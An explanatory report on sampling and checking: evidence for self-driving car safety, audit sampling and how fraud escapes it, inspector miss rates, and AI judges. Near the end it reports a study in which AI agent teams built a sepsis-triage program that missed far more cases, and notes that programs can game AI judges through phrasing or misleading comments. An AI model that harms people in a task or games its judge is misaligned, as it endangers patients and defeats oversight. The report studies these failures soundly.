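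The argument applies to particular rates and amounts of testing, so strong evidence is still possible for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it met their requirement. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and said that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They said the main doubts were now about the tests themselves, such as whether the testing software could reliably recognise a wrong answer. They also complained that people credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show, which they had never proposed.

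### Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated how many miles self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

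Engineers who build a car know more about it than its mileage, though. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how the required mileage changes with their prior confidence in the car. If they are already 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple, thoroughly verified backup system, they need 69 million miles without a death. If they are only 10% sure, they need 476 million. Both figures are based on the cautious assumption that, if the engineers are wrong, the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, which is the hardest case to detect.

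This helps careful engineers, but the result then depends heavily on the evidence they had before the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, and that each failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing required. Software updates also cause difficulties. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, the old miles help very little and the new version needs about 170 million more.

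The strongest reply to RAND is that a large fleet can drive the required distance. One of RAND's targets was 8.8 billion miles, which it said would take 100 cars about 400 years. Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), in a mailing-list exchange with Strigini, called this calculation "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years.

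Later evidence partly supports Jones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. This is strong evidence that its taxis have fewer serious crashes. Deaths alone are harder to compare precisely, because at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance.

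But a fleet that size is already carrying the public, so most of the evidence is collected after the decision to let it on the road. The sensible response is to start with a small fleet and expand it as its safety record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a formal version of this, "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe driving justifies a limited amount of further driving. Expanding in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt before anyone finds it, but the first passengers still take a risk that nobody has measured well.

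### Putting the checks where the harm is

An office that can make 200 checks can do better than spread them evenly. The oldest method is to sort defects by seriousness, as the military standard MIL-STD-105D did in 1963. A *critical* defect is likely to make the product dangerous or stop a major system from doing its job, a *major* one is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less useful, and a *minor* one is not likely to do any of these. The buyer can set a different limit for each class and reject a batch over a single critical defect.

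Classifying defects by seriousness keeps many scratches from counting for more than one faulty brake, but it doesn't make the faulty brake easier to find. If one item in 1,000 has a critical defect, a sample of 125 items will contain no such item 88% of the time, however strict the acceptance rule. Chirico (2018) argued in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling* that most plans in a new aerospace standard, which allows no defects in the sample, protect the buyer less well than their older military counterparts did at the poor quality levels the military plans were designed to catch. The military standard let the buyer require the supplier to check every item for critical defects.

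Checking every item is often too expensive, but the office may be able to check every high-stakes item, much as auditors do with the largest amounts in a company's accounts. If the office can identify 150 of its 10,000 items as the ones where a serious error could happen, it can check all of them and have 50 checks left for the rest. This method depends on identifying the right items. A serious error among the other 9,850 has only about a 0.5% chance of being included in those 50 checks, compared with 2% if the office had used all 200 checks on an ordinary random sample.

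If the risky group is too large to check in full, the office can *oversample* it by checking a larger share of that group than of the rest. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items are risky and five of these contain a serious error. A random sample of 200 from the whole batch has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five. If the office takes 150 of its checks from the risky group and 50 from the rest, the chance rises to 83%.

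The results then need *reweighting*, because risky items are overrepresented in the sample. Each risky item checked stands for 500/150, or about 3.3 items, and each ordinary one stands for 9,500/50, or 190. If the office finds nine errors of any kind in the risky group and one in the rest, it should estimate 30 + 190 = 220 errors in the batch, or 2.2%. Dividing ten errors by 200 checks without reweighting would give 5%. But 190 of the 220 estimated errors come from a single ordinary item. If that item had been right, the estimate would have fallen to 0.3%, although by the rule of three, up to about 6% of the 9,500 ordinary items could still have been wrong.

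Engineers who test self-driving cars similarly simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic. To estimate the real accident rate from the results, they need to know how often each situation occurs on the road and whether the simulation matches real driving. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically depend on validated models or detailed data, which may not exist.

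Counting near misses can also help, since they are more common than serious errors. If one item in 100 has a near miss, and one near miss in 50 turns into a serious error, then serious errors affect one item in 5,000. The office's 200 checks will probably find a couple of near misses, each of which is a chance to fix something before it does harm. But the one-in-50 rate can't be estimated from these checks and has to come from a record of actual serious errors. That rate can also change. A new procedure might halve the number of near misses by removing only harmless ones, which would leave serious errors as common as before.

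Test drivers of self-driving cars produce a record of this kind whenever they take over from the computer. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these take-overs useful for planning but reject it as a basis for claims about safety. The details of each event also matter. A car's safety monitor can brake for nothing or fail to brake for a pedestrian, and Salako and Muhammad showed that recording both simply as "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the people using the log are trying to be cautious.

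## What does a financial audit sample assure, and how can fraud escape it?

A well-designed audit sample gives good evidence that a recorded total isn't overstated by more than a chosen amount, if the auditor recognises the errors in the items examined. It gives much weaker evidence about any single payment. A fraud can escape because it is small, it never reached the records, its paperwork looks genuine, or the person behind it knew where the auditor would look.

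### How much error an auditor can tolerate

Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to a reader. They offer *reasonable assurance*, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, accepts some uncertainty because examining everything would usually cost more than it is worth. Its standard on sampling is *AS 2315*.

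Under this standard, the auditor first sets a *tolerable misstatement* for each account. This is the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. If an error of $800,000 would be material to the company as a whole, the auditor might tolerate only $500,000 in its payments.

The auditor can go wrong in two ways. The *risk of incorrect acceptance* is the risk that the sample supports a total that is materially wrong, much like the consumer's risk in a factory. The *risk of incorrect rejection* is the risk that the sample casts doubt on a total that is sound. A wrong rejection usually only adds work, because the auditor investigates further and discovers the mistake, whereas a wrong acceptance leaves the auditor with no reason to keep looking.

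The auditor has to project the errors in the sample onto the whole account to judge the result. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is 5% of the items, so the projected overstatement is $3,000 ÷ 0.05, or $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the account would fail. A projection just below the limit would also be worrying, because a different sample could easily have contained more errors.

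### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

If an auditor picks invoices at random, a $50 invoice is as likely to be in the sample as a $50,000 one. *Monetary-unit sampling* picks dollars instead, so larger invoices are more likely to be chosen. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, compares each dollar to a hook that snags the whole transaction containing it.

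Suppose a company recorded $10 million of payments and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $500,000, or 5%. By the rule of three, the auditor needs 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 selections, or one for every $166,667. The selection works as follows:

1. Pick a random number between 1 and 166,667, such as 40,000.
2. Go down the list of payments, keeping a running total. Select the payment that contains the 40,000th dollar, then the one that contains the 206,667th, and so on in steps of 166,667.
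3. Examine the whole of each selected payment.

If 5% of the dollars are false and scattered through the list, the chance that all 60 selections miss them is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An auditor who accepts the total after a clean sample therefore takes a risk of incorrect acceptance of about 5%.

Any payment of $166,667 or more is certain to be in the sample. A payment half that size has a 50% chance of being selected, and a single false payment of $5,000 has a 3% chance. The next table shows how the chance changes when a thief makes several false payments scattered through the list.

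| False payments | Total stolen | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One of $5,000 | $5,000 | 3% |
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | 26% |
| One of $50,000 | $50,000 | 30% |
| Forty of $5,000 | $200,000 | 70% |
| One of $200,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| A hundred of $5,000 | $500,000 | 95% |

Splitting a theft into small payments helps the thief only a little, because the chance of detection depends mainly on the total. The auditor designed the sample to catch about 95% of overstatements as large as $500,000, and it does, but a thief who stops at $50,000 will probably escape detection.

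Errors are often partial. Suppose a selected payment of $2,000 should have been $1,600, so 20% of it is wrong. The auditor assumes that 20% of the $166,667 it represents is also wrong, which gives a projected error of $33,333. Because the sample may by chance understate the true error, the AICPA method adds 1.75 times the projected error to the $500,000 that even a clean sample can't rule out. The upper limit on the total error is then about $558,000, more than the auditor can tolerate.

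A sample of 60 therefore leaves no room for even one small error. Auditors who expect some errors start with a larger sample. If they expect $50,000 of error, the AICPA method subtracts 1.6 times that amount from the tolerable misstatement, then divides by three. This gives one selection per $140,000, or about 72 in all. With this larger sample, the same 20% error would give an upper limit of $469,000, and the account would pass.

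The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. A debt of $500,000 that the company has recorded as $1,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection, and a debt recorded as zero cannot be selected.

### Relying on other evidence

Auditors rarely depend on a sample alone. They also test the company's controls, such as the rule that a second person must approve each payment, and they compare the accounts with earlier years and with other figures. An appendix to AS 2315 combines these sources in a formula:

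AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk that a material error goes undetected. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's comparisons miss it, and TD is the risk that the sample misses it.

Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and assumes that an error is certain to arise. The auditor also thinks the controls would miss half of such errors, and the comparisons would miss 30% of those that get past the controls. The sample can then have a risk of 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. For the $10 million of payments, this cuts the sample from 60 selections to 22.

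The saving is real only if the other defences work against the particular error. A senior manager who can override the approval rule may also be able to invent figures that make this year look like last year. Neither defence would then stop the fraud, and the overall risk would be 33% instead of 5%. The PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid and warns that it leaves out some factors.

Auditors can also rely on controls without good reason. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors criticised an audit in which the firm had tested too few sales. The firm had chosen the sample size assuming that certain controls worked, but had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the sales.

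### How large firms choose their samples

In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the national offices of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and two other international firms. When testing controls, the firms typically wanted 90% to 95% confidence, planned for no failures and would tolerate a failure rate of 5% to 10%. These inputs give samples of 22 to 59 items.

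When testing amounts, the firms mostly used between 10 and 100 items, and they required confidence levels from 30% to about 95%. One firm accepted 30% when the risk of error was low, the controls were good and the auditor's comparisons were effective. At that level, an auditor could test the $10 million of payments with only seven selections, but would miss a $500,000 overstatement about 70% of the time, so a clean result means very little without the other evidence.

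Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, where the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern or random numbers. Only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. PCAOB rules permit haphazard selection, but Christensen and colleagues pointed out that a random sample is easy to draw in a spreadsheet and that people often struggle to pick without bias.

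All six firms generally required auditors to project errors from the sample to the whole population. One forbade them to treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection. Another said its teams treated errors as one-offs less than half the time and didn't have to consult anyone outside the team. In the PCAOB's example, calling the errors one-offs would reduce the estimate from $60,000 to $3,000. An auditor should need strong evidence to exclude an error this way, since when a small sample contains errors, the unsampled items probably contain similar ones. One respondent admitted that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small.

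### What more checks cannot fix

The PCAOB distinguishes *sampling risk* from *nonsampling risk*. Sampling risk is the risk that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item in the same way would. A larger sample reduces this risk but not nonsampling risk, which covers all the other ways an audit can fail.

An auditor who samples recorded items won't find the ones that were left out. If a company hides a debt by leaving a supplier's bill out of its books, the auditor could examine every recorded bill without learning of it. To find it, the auditor has to start from a source that would contain the missing item. Payments made after year-end may show bills the company owed but hadn't recorded, and shipping documents may show sales that were never recorded.

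An auditor may also examine a false item and accept it. Suppose a thief supports each of the forty $5,000 payments in the table with a forged invoice, and the auditor recognises only one forgery in five. The chance of catching the thief drops from 70% to about 21%. Even the 21% figure is right only if the auditor has an independent chance of noticing each forgery. If all forty come from the same convincing template, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the others.

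Evidence from outside the company is harder to forge. In one of the AICPA guide's case studies, an auditor named Jones wrote to 115 customers of an electrical supplier and asked what they owed. Ninety replied, and three of them reported lower balances than those in the books. Jones checked the remaining 25 accounts by other means. Such letters can expose an invented debt, unless the customer is part of the fraud or the company has supplied a false address.

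The PCAOB says that good planning, supervision and quality control can make nonsampling risk negligible, and its formula is based on the assumption that they have. Its inspectors regularly find audits in which this assumption looks doubtful.

### What inspectors find when they check the auditors

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits after the auditors have signed them. Their most serious type of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm had not gathered enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls, though the accounts may still be right. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

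| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

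These percentages don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits they think are risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team working on special topics chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random selections is reassuring, but it could also happen if a fifth of the firm's audits were deficient.

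The sharp improvement in 2025 is also hard to interpret. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, was sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculated a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's improvement since 2024 was due to luck in which audits the inspectors chose. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. Kramer suspected that inspections had become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced most of its board and cut its budget.

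Kramer acknowledged that this was speculation, since the inspection process is confidential. The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. To find out, someone would have to give the same audit files to inspectors applying the old and the new standards.

### How many frauds auditors find

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. External auditors audited the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations, but were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds. Tips uncovered 43%, internal audit 15% and management review 13%.

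The 2% doesn't measure how often audits catch fraud, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that people never attempted because they feared an audit. Most of the cases were also too small for an auditor to look for. The median loss was $104,000, about a fifth of the tolerable misstatement in the example with $10 million of payments. In cases that external auditors detected first, the median loss was more than $300,000.

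Falsified financial statements are closer to what auditors are trained to find. They appeared in only 6% of the cases but had a median loss of $1 million. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. Executives are also best placed to override the controls that auditors rely on.

More than half of the tips came from employees, who may know that a supplier doesn't exist or that a manager's brother owns it. An auditor who has only the invoice may be unable to tell. A company that wants to find smaller frauds should therefore give its staff a safe way to report them and not expect the annual audit to find them.

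### When someone anticipates the check

A dishonest manager can put a false payment wherever a check seems least likely, whereas chance errors occur regardless of where the auditor checks. Game theorists call this kind of contest between manager and auditor an *inspection game*. One player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check, and neither knows the other's choice.

Suppose a false payment would gain the manager an amount G. The auditor examines it with probability a and, on examining it, recognises the fraud with probability d, the catch rate. A manager who is caught has to give back the gain and also suffers a penalty P, such as a fine or a lost career. The average payoff from cheating is

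(1 − ad) × G − ad × P

Cheating doesn't pay if this is less than zero, which is true when

ad > G ÷ (G + P)

If a manager would gain $5,000 from a false payment if undetected and face a penalty worth $45,000 if caught, the chance of being caught must exceed 10% to deter the fraud. An auditor who recognises half of the false payments examined must therefore examine more than 20% of payments. At the same recognition rate, a sample that gives each $5,000 payment a 3% chance of selection would deter the manager only if the penalty were worth more than about $328,000.

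Neither player can safely stick to one choice. The manager will cheat if the auditor never checks. Constant checking keeps the manager honest, but then the auditor is tempted to stop paying for checks that find nothing. At the game's balance point, or *equilibrium*, both act at random. Suppose a check costs $100 and catching a false payment saves $5,000. In equilibrium, the auditor examines 20% of payments and the manager cheats on 4% of them. A check then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $100, which equals its cost.

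Raising the penalty in this model reduces the checking but not the cheating. If the penalty goes up to $95,000, the auditor needs to examine only 10% of payments, and the manager still cheats on 4%. An auditor can do better by making a binding promise to examine slightly more than the required share. The manager then has no reason to cheat, but the auditor has to keep paying for checks that find nothing. A company that cuts its checks because they never find anything may give the manager a reason to cheat again.

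The auditor should announce the rate of checking but keep the choice of items secret. A thief who knows that the auditor checks every payment over $10,000 and nothing else will make payments of $9,900. The auditor can reveal that they will check all of the largest payments, as long as smaller ones still have a real chance of being checked. No penalty will deter fraud in transactions that have no chance of being checked, such as those missing from the records.

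Random selection helps because even the auditor can't predict it. Haphazard selection is easier to guess because an auditor may have habits, such as avoiding thick files. When monetary-unit sampling uses fixed steps, anyone who knows the step size and one selected dollar can work out all the others. PCAOB inspectors choose some audits at random, partly to be unpredictable. In ACFE's data, organisations that used surprise audits had lower losses and detected fraud faster, although they may also have been better run in other ways.

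The model assumes that the manager knows the odds and cares only about the average payoff. Real managers may overestimate their own cleverness, or be honest whatever the odds. Measuring how much the threat of a check changes what people do requires an experiment.

### An experiment with village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran such an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% and had officials announce this in advance.

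To measure how much money had gone missing, engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything used in each road, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village had reported spending. Counting the frauds that auditors discovered would have been misleading, because more audits can uncover more fraud even while they reduce the total.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, enough to make the audits worth their cost. Olken also tried getting more villagers to help monitor the projects, but this had little effect on average. It reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials.

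This is strong evidence that audits can deter theft, because villages were assigned to them at random. But raising the probability of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by only eight percentage points. The deterrence condition suggests a possible reason. With a 4% chance of an audit, the penalty would have to be more than 24 times the gain to deter theft, even if auditors caught every case. With a guaranteed audit that catches half of cases, the penalty would still have to be larger than the gain. If local officials expected auditors to miss a great deal, or expected little punishment, a guaranteed audit would not have deterred all of them. The experiment also compared rare audits with guaranteed ones, so it can't show how much a rise from 4% to 20% would achieve.

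### Testing every transaction

Software can now apply a test to every transaction in a company's records. It might match each payment with an order and a delivery note, or look for bills paid twice. Lynn (2024) gives the examples of picking out all transactions above a certain amount or all those processed by a particular person. Because the test covers every transaction, it has no sampling risk.

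All the nonsampling risk remains. The software can't test a transaction that isn't in the file, and a forged invoice that matches a forged order will pass. The data may also be wrong. In another of the Deloitte audits that inspectors criticised, the firm tested customer discounts using a report the client had produced, without checking its accuracy. Testing every line of that report would not have made up for the missing check.

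Full testing also produces many false alarms. Suppose a company has a million transactions, 20 of them fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 16 frauds and about 10,000 honest transactions. If the auditors have time to investigate only 200 flagged items, chosen at random, they have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one fraud. This is far better than the 0.4% chance from 200 items drawn from the whole file, but the auditors still face sampling risk because they investigate only some of the flagged items. Ranking those items by how suspicious they look could improve the odds further, if the ranking is accurate.

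ACFE found that automated monitoring was the first to detect 3% of frauds, only slightly more than external audit. That figure doesn't show how well the software works, because many of the organisations may not have used it, and investigators may have learned of some of what it flagged in another way. Organisations that monitored their data proactively had lower losses and found frauds sooner.

The PCAOB (2024) adopted amendments on this kind of software. They already apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to select items for investigation must determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls. If they use one procedure for several purposes, they must achieve each one. In the SEC's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, a commissioner stressed that auditors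 need sufficient appropriate evidence whether or not they use such tools.

A different set of changes takes effect on 15 December 2026, after a one-year postponement (PCAOB, 2025). The main one is QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' quality control systems. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC gave final approval to amendments on 2 November, and Prickett (2026) confirmed in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the effective date had not changed. Also on 15 December, the PCAOB will amend the paragraph of AS 2315 on nonsampling risk. That paragraph already directs firms to reduce this risk through planning, supervision and quality control, since no sample size can reduce it.

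## How often do checkers miss the errors in front of them?

Human inspectors miss about one defect in five on typical industrial tasks, and a larger share when defects are rare. AI checkers also miss errors, at rates that vary by task. A sampling plan protects a buyer only against errors that the checker recognises, so any figure that assumes a perfect checker overstates the protection.

### The catch rate and the false alarm rate

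If a checker recognises only a share d of the errors in the items checked (the catch rate), each randomly chosen item produces a recognised error with probability p × d. The chance of finding at least one in n checks is then

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of items are wrong, a checker who catches 80% of errors needs 373 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 299 for a perfect checker. Checking more items can't always make up the difference. If a batch contains a single bad item, that checker still has only an 80% chance of catching it after looking at every item.

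Missed errors also make acceptance plans more lenient. If checkers catch 80% of errors, the plan that checks 100 items and allows two errors accepts 23% of batches with a 5% error rate, compared with 12% if they catch every error.

Checkers also flag items that are right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the good items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
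|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right items | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All items | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 flagged items, or 29%, are really wrong.

The share of items flagged is pd + (1 − p)f, where f is the false alarm rate. Without false alarms, this checker would report an error rate of 0.8%, which is too low. With them, the reported rate is 2.8%, almost three times the true rate. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 9% of items are wrong. Below that rate the checker reports too many errors, and above it too few. False alarms also hurt suppliers, because at a 2% false alarm rate the plan that samples 100 items and allows two errors would reject about a third of perfect batches unless somebody rechecks the flagged items.

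### What human inspectors catch

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks. Very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have error rates as low as one in 1,000. Recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to reveal surface cracks, found detection rates of around 50%. Inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they reject good parts.

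See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. If one part in 100 were defective, only about 2% of the parts they rejected would have a defect.

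Accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of defect, which an average doesn't show. Inspectors in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) checked small foil tabs after training until they reached 90% accuracy. In preliminary results, their accuracy still ranged from about 10% for some defect types to 90% for others. A manager who assumes an 80% catch rate for every defect could be badly wrong about the most important one.

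The catch rate also depends on how willing an inspector is to reject a part. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell good parts from bad. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) applied the theory to factory work. In its simplest form, every part gives the inspector an impression of how faulty it looks. The impressions of good and bad parts follow two overlapping bell curves, and the inspector rejects any part whose impression is above a threshold. An inspector with the averages from See's experiment who raised the threshold until only 5% of good parts were rejected would catch 41% of the bad ones. So a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of good parts rejected.

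Most of these figures come from people who checked every item they received. The figures probably apply to sampling too, because *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979) tested 60 students and found that accuracy data from 100% inspection also held when the students sampled.

Differences between inspectors also add uncertainty. Deming's *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) considers inspectors who check 51 items each. If each inspector's results are even slightly correlated (0.04), the variance of the estimated error rate is 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3 times as large as it would be if a different inspector had checked each item. Five inspectors making 255 checks in total then provide only as much precision as 85 inspectors making one check each.

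### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Checkers who seldom see errors come to expect none, and they miss a larger share of those that occur. Harris (1968), in *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy*, compared defect rates from 16% down to 0.25% and found that accuracy fell as defects became rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found the same effect in the laboratory, where people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

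Rare errors take even more checks to find when their rarity lowers the catch rate. If one item in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who catches 80% of errors needs 3,744 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If rarity lowers the catch rate to 50%, the checker needs 5,990. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* points out that sampling plans that allow for inspector error usually treat it as constant, although many studies show that it changes with the quality of the incoming work.

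The effect doesn't appear in every study. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied how often chest X-rays showed an abnormality, from 28% down to 2%, and found no significant change in how well 14 radiologists and trainees performed. But they measured the ability to tell normal from abnormal images across all possible thresholds. Rarity may leave that ability intact but make people demand stronger evidence before they report an abnormality, in which case they could still miss more tumours.

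Some of the laboratory misses also came from pressing the wrong button. When experimenters let 20 young adults correct their previous answer, many realised they had pressed "absent" too quickly, and misses fell sharply. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, but people still missed many of the rare targets.

Feedback seems to help more reliably, though a reviewer who never hears about missed errors doesn't get it. Embrey's laboratory inspectors adjusted their thresholds to a new defect rate from one session to the next if they learned how they were doing, and within a session if someone warned them of the change. In another of the Wolfe group's experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert through long stretches with few targets.

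### Why a second checker helps less than expected

Two independent checkers who each catch 80% of errors should together catch 96%. In the MIT lecture *Quality Tools and Topics*, Weigel used this reasoning to show how expensive it is to rely on inspection. Students had 30 seconds to circle every letter F on a page, and a neighbour then had 30 seconds to mark the ones they had missed. They caught about 68%. Weigel calculated that at a rate of 70%, it would take more than 11 inspectors in a row to let through only one defect per million.

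Assuming that checkers miss errors independently is optimistic, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a 95% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 45% catch rate, so that each checker catches 70% on average. If their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 9% of errors. In this example they both miss 15%, and nearly all of those are hard errors. With twelve checkers, independence would let through about 0.5 errors per million, compared with about 380 per million here.

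The second checker also has fewer errors to find, because the first has already removed most of them. *Pairing Human and Machine Vision in Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1993) describes how detection falls at each stage of reinspection for this reason. Sending only the doubtful items to a second person may not help much either, because inspectors can be wrong about items they feel sure of. See's experiment included a second inspection of parts that the first inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results looked promising, but See concluded that the method was neither effective nor efficient.

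In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming objected that two inspectors may each rely on the other to do the job. He thought that double inspection could therefore be less reliable than single inspection, because dividing responsibility leaves nobody responsible. This would require the inspectors to relax a good deal. Suppose each catches 80% of errors when working alone, and their misses are independent. If each catches only 50% when someone else is also checking, the pair catches 75%, but if each catches 70%, the pair catches 91%. A company can measure how much its inspectors relax by comparing what they catch when they work alone with what they catch when they know that a second check will follow.

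*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among AI agents. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. A single agent running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model tended to favour safety over cost. A team of nine agents running the same model, one manager and eight programmers, built programs that caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases, 59 percentage points below the single agent's.

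Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. Three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap: whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

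The evidence that review alone was not enough is stronger than the evidence about why, partly because the agents' behaviour was coded from transcripts by another AI model that knew how each run had turned out. The gap also varied a great deal. It was only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task, and three points for Mythos Preview on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

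### AI models as checkers

An AI model that checks work, often called an *AI judge*, can look at every item cheaply, but it still misses some errors and raises some false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly matched three of the other 94 (3%).

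Accuracy on one kind of work may not carry over to another. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent tests of AI judges. One, a 2026 comparison of 26 models that judge computer code, found that verdicts could change with the order of the answers, the names of variables or misleading comments. A 2025 test of 11 models that judge whether text is safe found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could substantially change the result. A program that learns to score well with such a judge could raise its scores without improving its work.

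Total error counts can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether titles recommended by AI models existed in a catalogue. It made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled out, so the estimated rate was off by only four percentage points even though 24 verdicts were wrong. The judge was accurate enough for estimating a rate, but not for deciding which titles to remove.

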